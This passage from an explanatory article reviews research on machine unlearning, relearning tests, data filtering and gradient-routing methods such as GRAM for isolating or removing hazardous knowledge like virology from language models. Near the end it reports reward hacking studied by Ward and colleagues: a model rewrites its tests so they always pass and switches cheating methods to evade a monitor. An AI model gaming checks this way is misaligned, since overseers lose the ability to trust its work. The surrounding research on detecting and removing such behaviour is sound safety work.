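where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In the example with two weights, lowering b fails this test because a still reveals the answer.

Most unlearning methods seem to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights of two open models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly stopped the models from using them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

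Hase, Lee and their colleagues show that a developer can stop a model from stating a fact without knowing where it is stored. They leave open whether erasing the fact requires knowing its location, because neither group checked whether the fact remained in the weights.

### Changing the layers that look a fact up

Researchers can check whether knowledge has been erased with a *relearning test*, in which they briefly retrain an unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and measure whether the rest comes back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used such a test in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to compare edits at different places in a model.

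Guo and colleagues relied on earlier work that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the activity for that name. Later attention heads and layers extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods like causal tracing, which measure how much each part of the network affects the output, tend to pick out the parts that extract the fact. Disabling those parts is like lowering b in the example above, because the lookup still takes place.

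To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activity at each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For a fair comparison, they let about the same number of weights change in the lookup layers as in the parts identified by causal tracing.

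When the question format changed to multiple choice, the models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup layers than after edits anywhere else. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still detect the original sport in the early layers almost perfectly. The models also relearned the original sports more easily after these edits. Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes restored up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half, compared with only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

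Guo and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Hase and colleagues. They also found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit, often no better than changing the whole model. They succeeded with a different way of locating knowledge, and they asked whether an edit lasts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether it works at all.

However, the evidence on relearning is narrow because it comes from a single task with three possible answers. With a broader set of facts, retraining brought back almost nothing, regardless of where the edit was made. When the researchers edited the facts about every athlete in one sport, the old answers came back easily in all cases. This is expected, because a model that relearns that half of a group plays basketball will predict the same for the other half.

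### Personal data scattered over random weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, ran a much larger test with known storage locations. They further trained two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, which were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. They picked these weights individually and at random, so in the 7B model each group's data was scattered over hundreds of millions of weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight.

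The models memorised much of the data and kept their general abilities. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too little to be useful. In early trials, assigning whole attention heads and MLP units instead of scattered weights made little difference to memorisation, so the models could apparently store the data in whatever arrangement of weights they had.

Three of the groups became the forget set and three the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then tested three existing methods:

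- *AlphaEdit* is the null-space editing method of Fang and colleagues, applied here to five MLP layers.
- *MemFlex* uses error signals to find parts of the model where the forget set and the retain set differ, and changes only those. It is one of the three methods that did worse than random choice for Lee and colleagues.
- *SimNPO* trains the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability and makes no attempt to locate them.

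They compared these with *OracleGrad*, a very simple method that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. But they let it change only the weights that they knew held the forget set.

To measure how well each method found the right weights, they calculated the probability that a random weight from the forget groups would show more change than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They tried several ways of measuring change and used the best score for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The last two columns give the share of tokens that the model still reproduced correctly.

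| Method | Score for location | Forgotten addresses | Retained details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The existing methods barely distinguished the right weights from the others. The scores were almost the same for the other kinds of data and for the 7B model, where SimNPO never scored above 0.516. OracleGrad scored high for location because it could change only the right weights, so its more important results are how well it removed the data and how little other damage it did. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

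AlphaEdit damaged the details it should have kept even more than the email addresses it should have removed. For the other kinds of data, the 1B model kept between 68% and 85% of the details it was meant to keep. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't separate the two sets because the questions had the same format and produced heavily overlapping activity. So two sets of facts can be stored in entirely separate weights and still produce similar activity. A method that chooses its changes by activity, as null-space methods do, then has few directions in which it can change the weights to remove one set without the other.

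Boglioni and colleagues also tested relearning by briefly retraining each model on personal data about other people, then counting how many of 100 people in the forget set it revealed details about. For email addresses, large parts of the forget set were still recoverable after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad.

SimNPO held up as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and licence numbers. In the 7B model, even MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, which Boglioni and colleagues could not explain. Durable removal therefore doesn't always require knowing where the knowledge is stored, at least against this fairly simple test. SimNPO and OracleGrad also tended to leak details of the same people, so some items may be hard to remove with any method.

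### What LACUNA says about spread and sharing

In LACUNA, each group's data was spread over a huge number of weights, yet a simple method could remove it when given the list of those weights. So being spread over many weights is not enough to make knowledge hard to erase.

But the design kept each group's data out of the other groups' weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. Ordinary text could also change those weights, yet OracleGrad did little damage to general knowledge, perhaps because a phone number has so little to do with the rest of a model's knowledge. Virology is closely related to medicine, so a list of the weights that hold virology would probably include many that are needed for medicine.

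It is also unclear how much of OracleGrad's advantage came from knowing the location, because it differs from SimNPO in its training objective as well as in the weights it may change. Lee and colleagues kept the objective the same and found no benefit from the right location, but they looked only at the models' answers. A relearning test on their models would help settle the question, because the models in which the wrong vectors were changed must still contain the facts.

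A developer with an ordinary model has no list of the weights that store the knowledge, and the existing methods did not find them. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that it may be better to confine sensitive training data to chosen parameters from the start, which may also make removal more durable.

### Why relearning some items brings back others

In LACUNA, training on some people's data could bring back details about others, even though one person's email address can't be inferred from another's. Researchers noticed this effect in small networks in the 1980s. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random associations, each pairing one string of ten zeros and ones with another. They then taught it five new associations, which damaged the old ones. When they retrained it on just ten of the old associations, the other 90 at first improved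 nearly as much.

Hinton and Plaut explain that each association is distributed over many connections. The new learning moved all the weights away from their old values. Retraining on a few old associations pushes the weights back towards their old values, which helps every other association that depends on those weights.

The two-key example from the mathematics of shared storage illustrates this. The keys are k<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and k<sub>2</sub> = (0.6, 0.8), and the jointly fitted weights (10, 5) give the correct output of 10 for both. Suppose later training moves the weights to (7, 1), and the outputs fall to 7 and 5. Relearning only the first item changes the weights to (10, 1), which restores the first output to 10 and also raises the second from 5 to 6.8.

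Relearning the first item can also make the second worse. If the weights had moved to (7, 9.5), the second output would be 11.8, and relearning the first item would raise it to 13.6, further from 10. But for these two keys, relearning the first item helps the second after damage in about 61% of all possible directions. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) calculates an average probability of 68% for random pairs of items in a network with two weights. It also proves that the probability is always above 50%, and that it approaches 100% as networks grow, provided the number of items grows in proportion.

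They also calculated that in a network with 100 weights that has learned 100 unrelated items and then been randomly damaged, relearning 90 of the items removes on average 90% of the error on the other ten. The damage is spread across 100 independent directions, and relearning 90 items corrects it in 90 of them. With 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 items removes only 9% of that error, because most of the damage is in directions that the relearned items don't use.

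This recovery depends on overlap. Hinton and Plaut point out that it disappears if the items are perpendicular, and Stone and Jupp say it requires shared connections. Overlap also causes collateral damage. When removing one item disturbs another, relearning the first will often help restore the second, which makes the unlearning easier to reverse.

Stone and Jupp call the effect *free-lunch learning*. They describe an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions improved people's memory of the rest, but not every human study has found this effect.

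The way a network forgets also affects whether relearning some items restores the others. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008), Stone and Jupp proved that if a network forgets because its weights fade towards zero, relearning some items makes recall of the others worse. Once the weights have faded completely, relearning 90 of 100 items is the same as learning them for the first time, and only adds crosstalk to the other ten. Unlearning methods that let weights fade might therefore leave less to recover than methods that move them to new values. But the proofs cover only simple linear networks with unrelated items, while transformers are nonlinear and store many related facts.

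### How much do unlearned language models still hold?

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test for language models that avoids an obvious problem. If researchers retrain a model on the facts it was supposed to lose, they can't tell whether those facts were still there or whether they have just taught them again. Deeb and Roger therefore divided the facts into two sets, chosen so that knowing one set is of almost no help in guessing the other. They retrained the model on one set and tested it on the other. They then compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

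recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

If the original model gets 60% of the questions right and the unlearned one gets 53%, the recovery rate is 88%.

They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on facts that an 8-billion-weight Llama model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events and the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. By this measure, the methods had suppressed most of the knowledge rather than erasing it.

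Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one experiment with RMU, Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, no better than guessing, yet retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. So heavy damage to a neighbouring subject is no evidence that a method has erased the dangerous knowledge.

RMU's design helps explain this. It changes only three layers, so any hazardous facts in the weights of other layers remain, and a single correction to the noise RMU produces could make many of them usable again.

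Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birth years for invented people, shortly before making it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing among four answers would give a rate of at least 25%, so retraining had recovered hardly any of the knowledge removed by those two methods. Knowledge that a model has only just acquired may be easier to remove than knowledge from its original training. This is a reason for caution about LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because both used facts that the researchers had added to a finished model.

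To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that they knew contained some. They trained the first half of its layers on people's birth years, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other people's birth years raised it to 83%.

Guo and colleagues borrowed this design for their test on athletes. Their 63% and 20% are shares of the lost accuracy that came back, so they can't be compared directly with the 88%.

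A high recovery rate is good evidence that the weights still hold the knowledge, but a low one doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to split into two halves so that practising one doesn't help with the other. If a model regains a capability after retraining, this test can't show whether it recovered what was hidden or learned the skill again.

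## Can a network be trained so that a dangerous capability stays separable?

A developer who trains a new model can choose in advance which weights will hold the dangerous knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues did this in LACUNA for invented personal data. Virology is harder to confine to chosen weights, because medicine and ordinary biology draw on it.

Training a network this way also tests the cell-assembly explanation of collateral damage, because overlap might only be a by-product of ordinary training, in which every document can change every weight. If a network can store virology in separate weights and still do well at everything else, distributed storage doesn't require overlap. If it does somewhat worse, the difference gives a rough idea of how much sharing weights helped.

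### Leaving the dangerous text out

The simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights is *data filtering*, removing the dangerous documents before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that leading developers increasingly do this. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found that filtered models resist retraining on dangerous material better than unlearned models do. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back.

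Filtering depends on identifying hazardous documents accurately. O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. A more selective classifier would remove less harmless text but miss more of the dangerous text. Dangerous passages also appear in documents that are mostly harmless.

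A filtered model also has one fixed set of knowledge. If a vaccine laboratory needs a model that knows advanced virology and the public should get one that doesn't, the developer has to train two models. Anthropic considers this too expensive for the largest models.

### Choosing which weights a document can change

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the dangerous text in training but controls where the network learns it. The network makes its predictions in the normal way, but as backpropagation carries the error signal back through the layers, the program multiplies the signal at chosen points by a number that depends on the text. A multiplier of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. A multiplier of 0 blocks the signal at that point, so the text can't change weights that receive the signal only from there.

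In their simplest test, Cloud and colleagues used a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the pictures. Without routing, a code learned from only half of the digits is good enough to rebuild the other half, so the digits naturally share a code. The researchers used routing to let the digits 0–4 shape only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5–9 only the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5–9 but produced almost the same picture every time for 0–4, so the overlap was avoidable in this small network.

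They also tried the method on virology, in a language model with 700 million weights. They picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. After training they deleted those units. The model's prediction error at first rose more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on the target, papers about hazardous biology (by 1.69).

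This changed after Cloud and colleagues repaired the model by retraining it for 32 steps on ordinary text. They then tried to bring the virology back by training on two of the hazardous papers. The error on hazardous biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, while the error on ordinary text was only 0.03 above. The 0.18 gap hardly changed when they left the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted units had learned more about virology than those words. But training on two papers is a weak attempt at recovery, and the need for repair means that the rest of the network had come to depend on the deleted units.

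### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues changed the method so that the rest of the network learns to work without the part that will be deleted. Their version is *Selective Gradient Masking*, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to make their six models. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of the same size on English Wikipedia, reserved the same small part of each layer for biology, and treated each article in one of three ways:

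| Article | While the model makes predictions | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the biology weights change |
| Not labelled as biology, 90% of these | All weights are active | All weights can change |
| Not labelled as biology, the other 10% | The biology weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |

For biology articles, the change to a weight is the ordinary one from backpropagation times a mask:

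Δw<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>ij</sub> · η · e<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>j</sub>

where m<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the weight belongs to the biology group and 0 if it doesn't. The program applies the mask only after it has calculated every error signal. The original method blocks the signals on their way back, which also distorts what the earlier layers learn. On Wikipedia, that version finished about where a model with filtered data was after a fifth of its training.

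The model learns to work without its biology weights by training on the articles in the last row of the table. At the end of training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set those weights to zero.

They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed the differences in terms of how much training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same error. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would have reached that error with 62% of its training.

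| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps on fewer subjects. Shilov and colleagues report their method's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some parts of their paper and 6% in others. At the same error on general or adjacent articles, their model retained less biology knowledge than either filtered model. They got similar results when they removed military history and warfare instead of biology.

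The 38% matters most for the cell-assembly explanation. The weak filter's 7% is roughly what a model loses on medicine and chemistry when it is trained without biology articles. Selective Gradient Masking caused a loss several times as large, even though its model was trained on all the data. Separation during training therefore kept the damage to general knowledge small but did not prevent damage to closely related subjects.

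The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain their model on 92 million tokens of biology to bring its error on the subject back to an ordinary model's level. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million. The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so their model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject.

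That comparison could be unfair, because a generally worse model may also learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general error matched the masked model's, and then retrained them. The masked model's error on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and then at about the same rate. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the biology had been removed only superficially, but that most of it was not easy to recover. In contrast, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

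However, the deleted weights had not held much biology. The model's penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, because biology articles could change only a tiny part of the network and the model had learned the subject badly. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with four times as many MLP units for biology, in which biology articles could also change the token embeddings and the weights that carry the MLP layers' results back to the residual stream. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after it. The model learned biology much better when the subject could share more weights with others, but deletion then left somewhat more of it behind.

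### A shared core with removable modules

Roland and colleagues built a network that people can use with or without each dangerous subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each MLP layer has a large core, which is always on, and several small modules that someone can switch on or off. The layer's output is

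core(h) + Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub> · E<sub>i</sub>(h)

where h is the input, E<sub>i</sub> is the module for subject i, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module are on. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it with a probability that the developer sets. On general text, the core always learns, and the program occasionally switches on a random module as well so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

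Roland and colleagues measure performance with a *compute ratio*. They record how an ordinary model's error on a subject falls during training, and fit a curve to it. Then

compute ratio = L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ) / L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ<sub>0</sub>)

where ℓ is the error of the model under test, ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary model's final error, and L<sup>−1</sup> gives the number of training steps at which the ordinary model reached a given error. If an ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and GRAM with its virology module off has the error that the ordinary model had at step 12,000, the compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A kept subject should score about 1 and a removed subject should score low. This is better than comparing raw errors, because error falls quickly early in training and very slowly later.

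Roland and colleagues' most informative experiment on sharing used a small model and computer-generated children's stories. Four topics, such as encounters with aliens, had modules, and stories on 44 other topics trained the core. The researchers varied how often stories on the four topics could change the core. They also compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The table gives compute ratios.

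| Method | Core topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never learns from the four topics | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, core learns from them 30% of the time | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, core always learns from them | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

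As the core learns more often from the four topics, the model scores higher on core topics, on the topics it keeps, and on the topics that were supposedly removed. So sharing helps the network but makes removal harder, as the cell-assembly explanation predicts. But the amount of sharing depends on a number that the developer chooses.

Even filtered models scored 0.78 on topics that were absent from their training data. A story about aliens uses mostly the same words and grammar as any other story, and a model learns these from the other topics. The two-key example showed the same effect.

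### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software. They trained the core on half of the batches on these subjects.

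GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on core text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering used five times as much computation because it needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. The ratio for core text was about 1 whether the module was on or off. In sample sentences, removing a module mainly made specialised words, such as "latency" in a sentence about a herpes virus, harder to predict, and had almost no effect on grammar and common words. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect when the researchers retrained the model.

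A simpler method did about as well. It trains the core without any text on the four subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another. With all four on, the model did worse at virology than with the virology adapter alone, whereas GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all its modules on. GRAM's four modules work in any combination, so one training run can supply 16 models.

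In smaller models, the choice between MLP modules and LoRA adapters as the removable parts made little difference when the training method was the same. Changing the training method made a larger difference. This supports the view that the separation depends more on how the network learns than on the type of part that holds the knowledge.

Separation also became clearer as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Across that range, filtered models stayed close to ordinary ones on core text and virology, which remained in their training data, but the larger ones fell further behind on the subjects that had been filtered out. GRAM followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn details found only in papers on the subject. If so, larger models have more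 specialised knowledge that a module can hold separately.

The trend has some weak points. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was too high because they changed how they combined the updates from small batches without adjusting another setting to match. They also used the same half-million tokens to try to restore removed subjects at every size, so the attempt became weaker relative to the model's training as the models grew.

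### When labels are missing

Filtering and gradient routing both rely on labels, and a developer with trillions of tokens won't label every dangerous document correctly. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding half the labels in models with 400 million weights. Filtering treated all the unlabelled text as safe, so the model learned the subjects it was meant to remove and reached an average compute ratio of 0.85 on them. The adapters did no better. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on and learning, and reached only 0.60 on those subjects once the modules were off. Its ratio on core text was 0.96, slightly worse than the 0.99 for filtering.

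Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation *absorption*. The virology module first learns some useful features from labelled virology papers. When the network later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those features are active and already improve its predictions. That leaves less error for the core to correct, so the core learns less from the paper.

For example, suppose the correct output is 10, and the model's output is a + b, where a is a weight in the module and b is a weight in the core. If both start at 0 and the model trains on unlabelled text, they receive equal updates and end at 5 each, so deleting the module removes only half of the output. But if labelled text has already raised a to 8, the remaining error is 2, and each weight rises by 1. The weights end at 9 and 1, so deleting the module removes nine-tenths of the output.

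Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes absorption, using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and defined *leakage* as the share of these that the model effectively learned outside the Spanish weights. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After they deleted the Spanish weights, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because unlabelled stories stay in the training data.

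Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. But these models are all tiny, and Spanish and English are easy to tell apart. Medicine and virology share far more vocabulary, so leakage between them could be much higher.

Absorption may also explain part of the 38% penalty on medicine and chemistry. A medical article on cell division contains biology even if it isn't labeled as biology. If the biology weights are active when the model trains on the article, they may absorb some of its content, and deleting them then removes knowledge that doctors need. Absorption works the same way on a dangerous document that someone forgot to label and a harmless one on a similar subject.

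### Is absorption like the growth of a cell assembly?

Gradient routing resembles learning in cell assemblies, where an existing assembly responds to a new experience similar to the old one and the connections that take part grow stronger. It also follows much the same plan as the experiment in which Han and colleagues erased a fear memory in mice. In both, researchers choose a part of the network, arrange for learning to happen there, and then delete that part.

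However, the mechanism of absorption is closer to the Widrow-Hoff rule than to Hebb's rule, because it needs an error signal that shrinks once the module has made the prediction correct. Hebb's rule would also strengthen the core's connections whenever the core was active.

A failed design supports this account of absorption. Cloud and colleagues gave the unwanted subject its own module but never passed unlabelled text through it, so the module couldn't reduce the error on that text, and no absorption took place. Shilov and colleagues found more direct evidence in the size of the updates. Unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the Spanish weights, but the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. This is only partial confirmation, because the size of an update doesn't show what the model learns from it.

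Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, looked for the same pattern in small models and didn't clearly find it. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak. GRAM's advantage with missing labels is well supported, but it is still a hypothesis that absorption causes it.

### Larger models and practical use

Ward and colleagues also ran what they believe are the largest experiments with gradient routing so far, on models with 8 and 32 billion weights. They wanted to remove *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it properly. For example, a model may replace its program's test with one that always passes. They froze an existing model, added two sets of new MLP units, and let the examples that a monitor had flagged as cheating change only one set. After training, they deleted that set to try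 to remove the cheating.

The monitor for the 8-billion-weight model detected only one kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised what it flagged, the model switched to another kind and cheated on about 26% of tasks. With gradient routing, cheating fell almost to zero after the deletion. For the 32-billion-weight model, the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples in the training data. That model then cheated on none of 99 test tasks, even when prompted to, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of them.

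These results make it more plausible that routing works in larger models, but they don't show that it can isolate a body of knowledge. Both models had finished their original training, and the method separated only what they learned afterwards. A tendency to cheat is also very different from knowledge of virology, which a model learns from many documents that teach it other things too.

No developer appears to have announced the release of a model that uses GRAM. Anthropic, which helped develop it, says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use, and adding modules would complicate training and deployment.

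Nearly all the evidence on removing knowledge this way comes from measuring prediction error. Shilov and colleagues couldn't test dangerous knowledge directly because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP. Developers also train a model further before releasing it, to make it follow instructions and solve problems, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the further training included biology problems, for instance, the core might learn from them the knowledge that was supposed to stay in the module.

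The method also does not stop a user from pasting a virology paper into the prompt. Models trained on filtered data can use dangerous information supplied this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect that their models can too.

### Knowledge with both good and bad uses

Cloud and colleagues point out that building a biological weapon requires much of the same knowledge that any biologist needs. Removing only the documents about weapons may leave a model able to work out the rest from general biology, and removing enough biology to prevent this would make the model useless to biologists. They suggest that gradient routing may offer a better trade-off by isolating a narrower set of abilities, but they don't claim that it avoids the trade-off altogether.

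None of these experiments isolated anything that narrow. Shilov and colleagues removed biology as a whole, and GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers in general. A narrower module would need labels that separate dangerous virology from the rest, and some knowledge can't be labeled that way. The same knowledge of how a virus gets into human cells can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Training can control which weights hold that knowledge, but no arrangement of weights can keep it for one purpose and remove it for the other. This limit would apply even in a network with no overlap between subjects.

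With GRAM, a developer can at least switch on the virology module only for certain users, such as a laboratory whose staff the developer has checked. Everyone else would lose the harmless uses of virology along with the dangerous ones.
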